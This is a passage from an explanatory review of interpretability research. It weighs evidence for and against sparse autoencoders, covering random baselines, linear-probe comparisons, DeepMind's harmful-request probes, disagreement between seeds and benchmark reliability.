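The exception was detecting a concept, such as a text's language or topic, from a single feature. An autoencoder with frozen random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as an ordinary one with the same number of active features. Success on this test is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned a concept, because one with over 70,000 features will have some that correlate by chance with almost any given concept.

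Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a vector well without finding the features that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of how people evaluate autoencoders, and don't reject the method.

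### Ordinary linear probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, those concepts should be useful for something. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence is grammatical. An ordinary probe learns to answer from the model's internal vector at the last token. For a sparse-autoencoder probe, they picked the features (usually 16 or 128) whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those.

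A researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with what they call a "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the best method on validation data and recorded only its test score. They did this once with five ordinary methods and once with the autoencoder probes added.

With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe was selected in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected this, so they made the tasks harder, thinking that interpretable features would help when evidence was scarce or misleading. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, flipped up to half the labels, and tested the probes on altered texts. On average, the autoencoders didn't help in any of these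 conditions.

In one easily traced failure, a feature that detected the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English texts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it was not active on the French phrase at all. English texts alone couldn't reveal that its label, "mentions of living rooms", was wrong.

An earlier Anthropic study had found that autoencoder probes had a slight advantage when they used every token. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same at first. Their autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use all tokens. The researchers then let the ordinary probes use all tokens too, through a single attention layer much like the one in Jain and Wallace's classifiers, and the autoencoder probes' share of wins fell from 19.6% to 8.7%.

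The group had made this kind of mistake itself. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, they write that their results had become "substantially more negative" than in a post a few months earlier. Autoencoder features had also helped them notice that one dataset contained many wrong labels, and that the AI-written texts in another ended in a full stop more often. They later found both problems with ordinary logistic regression. On the mislabelled sentences, however, a single autoencoder feature was right more often than the ordinary probe.

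### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on a more practically important task. They trained probes to detect harmful user requests to a chat model, then tested them on requests from other datasets, disguised with tricks that were absent from the training data. They had expected a probe based on a few readable features to transfer better than one that used the entire vector.

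The ordinary linear probe instead transferred best, scoring above 0.999 on the new requests. Probes on a single autoencoder feature did much worse and failed to fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fit the training data but transferred distinctly less well than the linear probe. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the vectors. The probes' scores barely dropped on familiar kinds of request but fell by about 0.04 to 0.05 on the new ones. The autoencoder had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, and using too few features can't explain that loss.

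Google DeepMind's interpretability team had said in an earlier update that its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Smith and colleagues now announced that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". The team would instead study what changes between versions of a model, models trained to deceive for research, and models that reason before answering. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but planned to keep using them as one tool among several.

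The DeepMind team stressed that its own experiment wasn't enough to justify the change. It had also considered other groups' negative results on detecting, steering and removing concepts, as well as known faults such as absorption. These sources weren't all independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had co-written both the DeepMind report and the study of 113 tasks. However, neither man had an obvious reason to want a negative result, and Rajamanoharan had led the development of two popular autoencoder designs.

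### Different seeds, different features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, using the same layer of the same model and the same texts in the same order. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

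Two autoencoders trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. In Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features had worse descriptions, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect this feature existed.

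The two explanations can't each be faithful to a different network, as they could in the 2019 seed comparisons, because both autoencoders explain the same language model. Both sets of features could still be correct but incomplete, much as several circuits can fit one network. The result does rule out the hope that one autoencoder lists all of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way of dividing up the model's vectors.

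Autoencoders with the older activity penalty agreed more than TopK ones. Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with more features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match across five seeds for an autoencoder with only 15 features.

Work from 2026 has reduced the problem but not solved it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests in its title that different runs may find different features in the same region of the vector space. In the example above, "law" and "France" span the same plane as "law" and "French law", so two runs could capture the same information and still disagree on a feature. The paper also builds an autoencoder by pooling the features of several runs and keeping the most stable ones. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder vector to its decoder vector during training and gets better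 agreement between seeds.

Training runs can also agree simply because they share the same starting values. *Aligned Training* says that one earlier design had seemed stable only for this reason. Paulo and Belrose had found a similar problem with Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders, which had all started from the same seed. This had probably helped an earlier study match features between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, says that the share of features that recur across seeds is still often under 50%, and recommends that researchers report it along with the reconstruction error.

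### Replies to the negative results

Sam Marks, whose work on circuits of autoencoder features had been one of the main positive results, objected to the DeepMind report in an online exchange with its authors. Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that transfer better, and saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers should rely on a few readable concepts, a question about interpretability in general. Another commenter added that a linear probe is close to ideal for finding a concept that people have defined in advance. A model may represent harm slightly differently from how people define it, and an autoencoder that correctly found the model's version would score worse as a result.

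The objection is fair for the probes on a few features, but it doesn't explain the loss of information in the rebuilt vectors. Smith and colleagues had already admitted in their report that they were no longer sure a perfect autoencoder should win. One of them replied that the size of the gap also mattered, since an autoencoder that had found the right concepts should at least have come close.

Marks preferred tests in which people use the labels, for example by deleting features they judge irrelevant. In an earlier study, Marks and colleagues had removed a classifier's reliance on gender this way, without data labelled by gender. But someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks agreed that this made the result less impressive.

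Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend sparse autoencoders on different grounds in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They point out that in the failed tests, researchers already knew the concept and wanted to detect it or make a model express it. Autoencoders, they argue, do better when the aim is to discover concepts that researchers don't already know. For example, when the task was to find which properties of a headline predict how many readers click on it, an autoencoder produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct questions to a language model did. In another example, Anthropic researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet had a feature for "rabbit" active before it began the second line, and they confirmed by intervention that it was planning the rhyme.

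This defence seems right about where the method is useful, though the study of headlines is by the same group. Faulty features also do less harm when they only suggest hypotheses. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can test this by labelling the headlines directly, without using the feature again. But accepting the defence means giving up much of the original claim, because a tool can suggest good hypotheses about headlines without describing how any model works. Smith and colleagues, for example, had found autoencoders helpful for noticing that only their harmless examples contained questions, which is a fact about the data.

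The remaining reply is that newer designs do better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found a slight but not statistically significant upward trend in standard conditions. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) claims an advantage for transcoders, which imitate what part of a model does to its input. But the advantage named in the title is interpretability, and random networks can also produce interpretable features.

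It is also hard to tell whether a new autoencoder design is better. Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* In some settings, two of its measures gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder had trained. Chanin then trained four variants of one recent design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those only measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds its input. On several others, the top-scoring variant differed with each seed. The most reliable test of a feature's quality was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets.

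Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and traced much of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. For example, one study that favored autoencoders for classification had compared them only with probes on the last token. They also reported that, in a test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from the model's ordinary vectors scored 84.5 and one computed from autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers.

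Lamsiyah and colleagues ask researchers to say whether they claim that a feature is readable, that it is useful, or that the model uses it, since each claim needs different evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg made nearly the same request about attention in 2020. Peng and colleagues cite more positive results, in which researchers can steer models well with autoencoders once they choose the right features.

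### How long the checks took

Most of these checks came much sooner than the equivalent ones for attention.

| Check | Attention heatmaps | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Method begins to spread | 2014 in translation, 2016 in text classification | September and October 2023 |
| Simple alternative | August 2019, uniform weights | February 2025, linear probes |
| Other random seeds | August 2019 | May 2024 for small autoencoders, January 2025 for large ones |
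| Network with random parameters | Not part of the 2019 exchange | October 2023 for one layer, January 2025 for larger models |

The checks on attention took about three years to appear, counting from its use in text classification. The main checks on sparse autoencoders took 16 or 17 months, and smaller studies had already reported failures against baselines in the autumn of 2024. The comparison somewhat favors the later field, because far more people were working on language models by then and the method spread faster.

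The original work on both attention and sparse autoencoders included an early version of a baseline check. In 2016, Yang and colleagues compared attention with a plain average. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues got a reassuring result using a random one-layer network, but more than a year later, Heap and colleagues found that it didn't hold for larger models. The seed comparison followed a similar course, since the 2024 studies had found over 90% agreement in smaller autoencoders of the older design.

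There is little sign that the attention dispute sped up the later checks. Heap and colleagues credit Adebayo and colleagues' work on image models but cite none of the main papers from the dispute.
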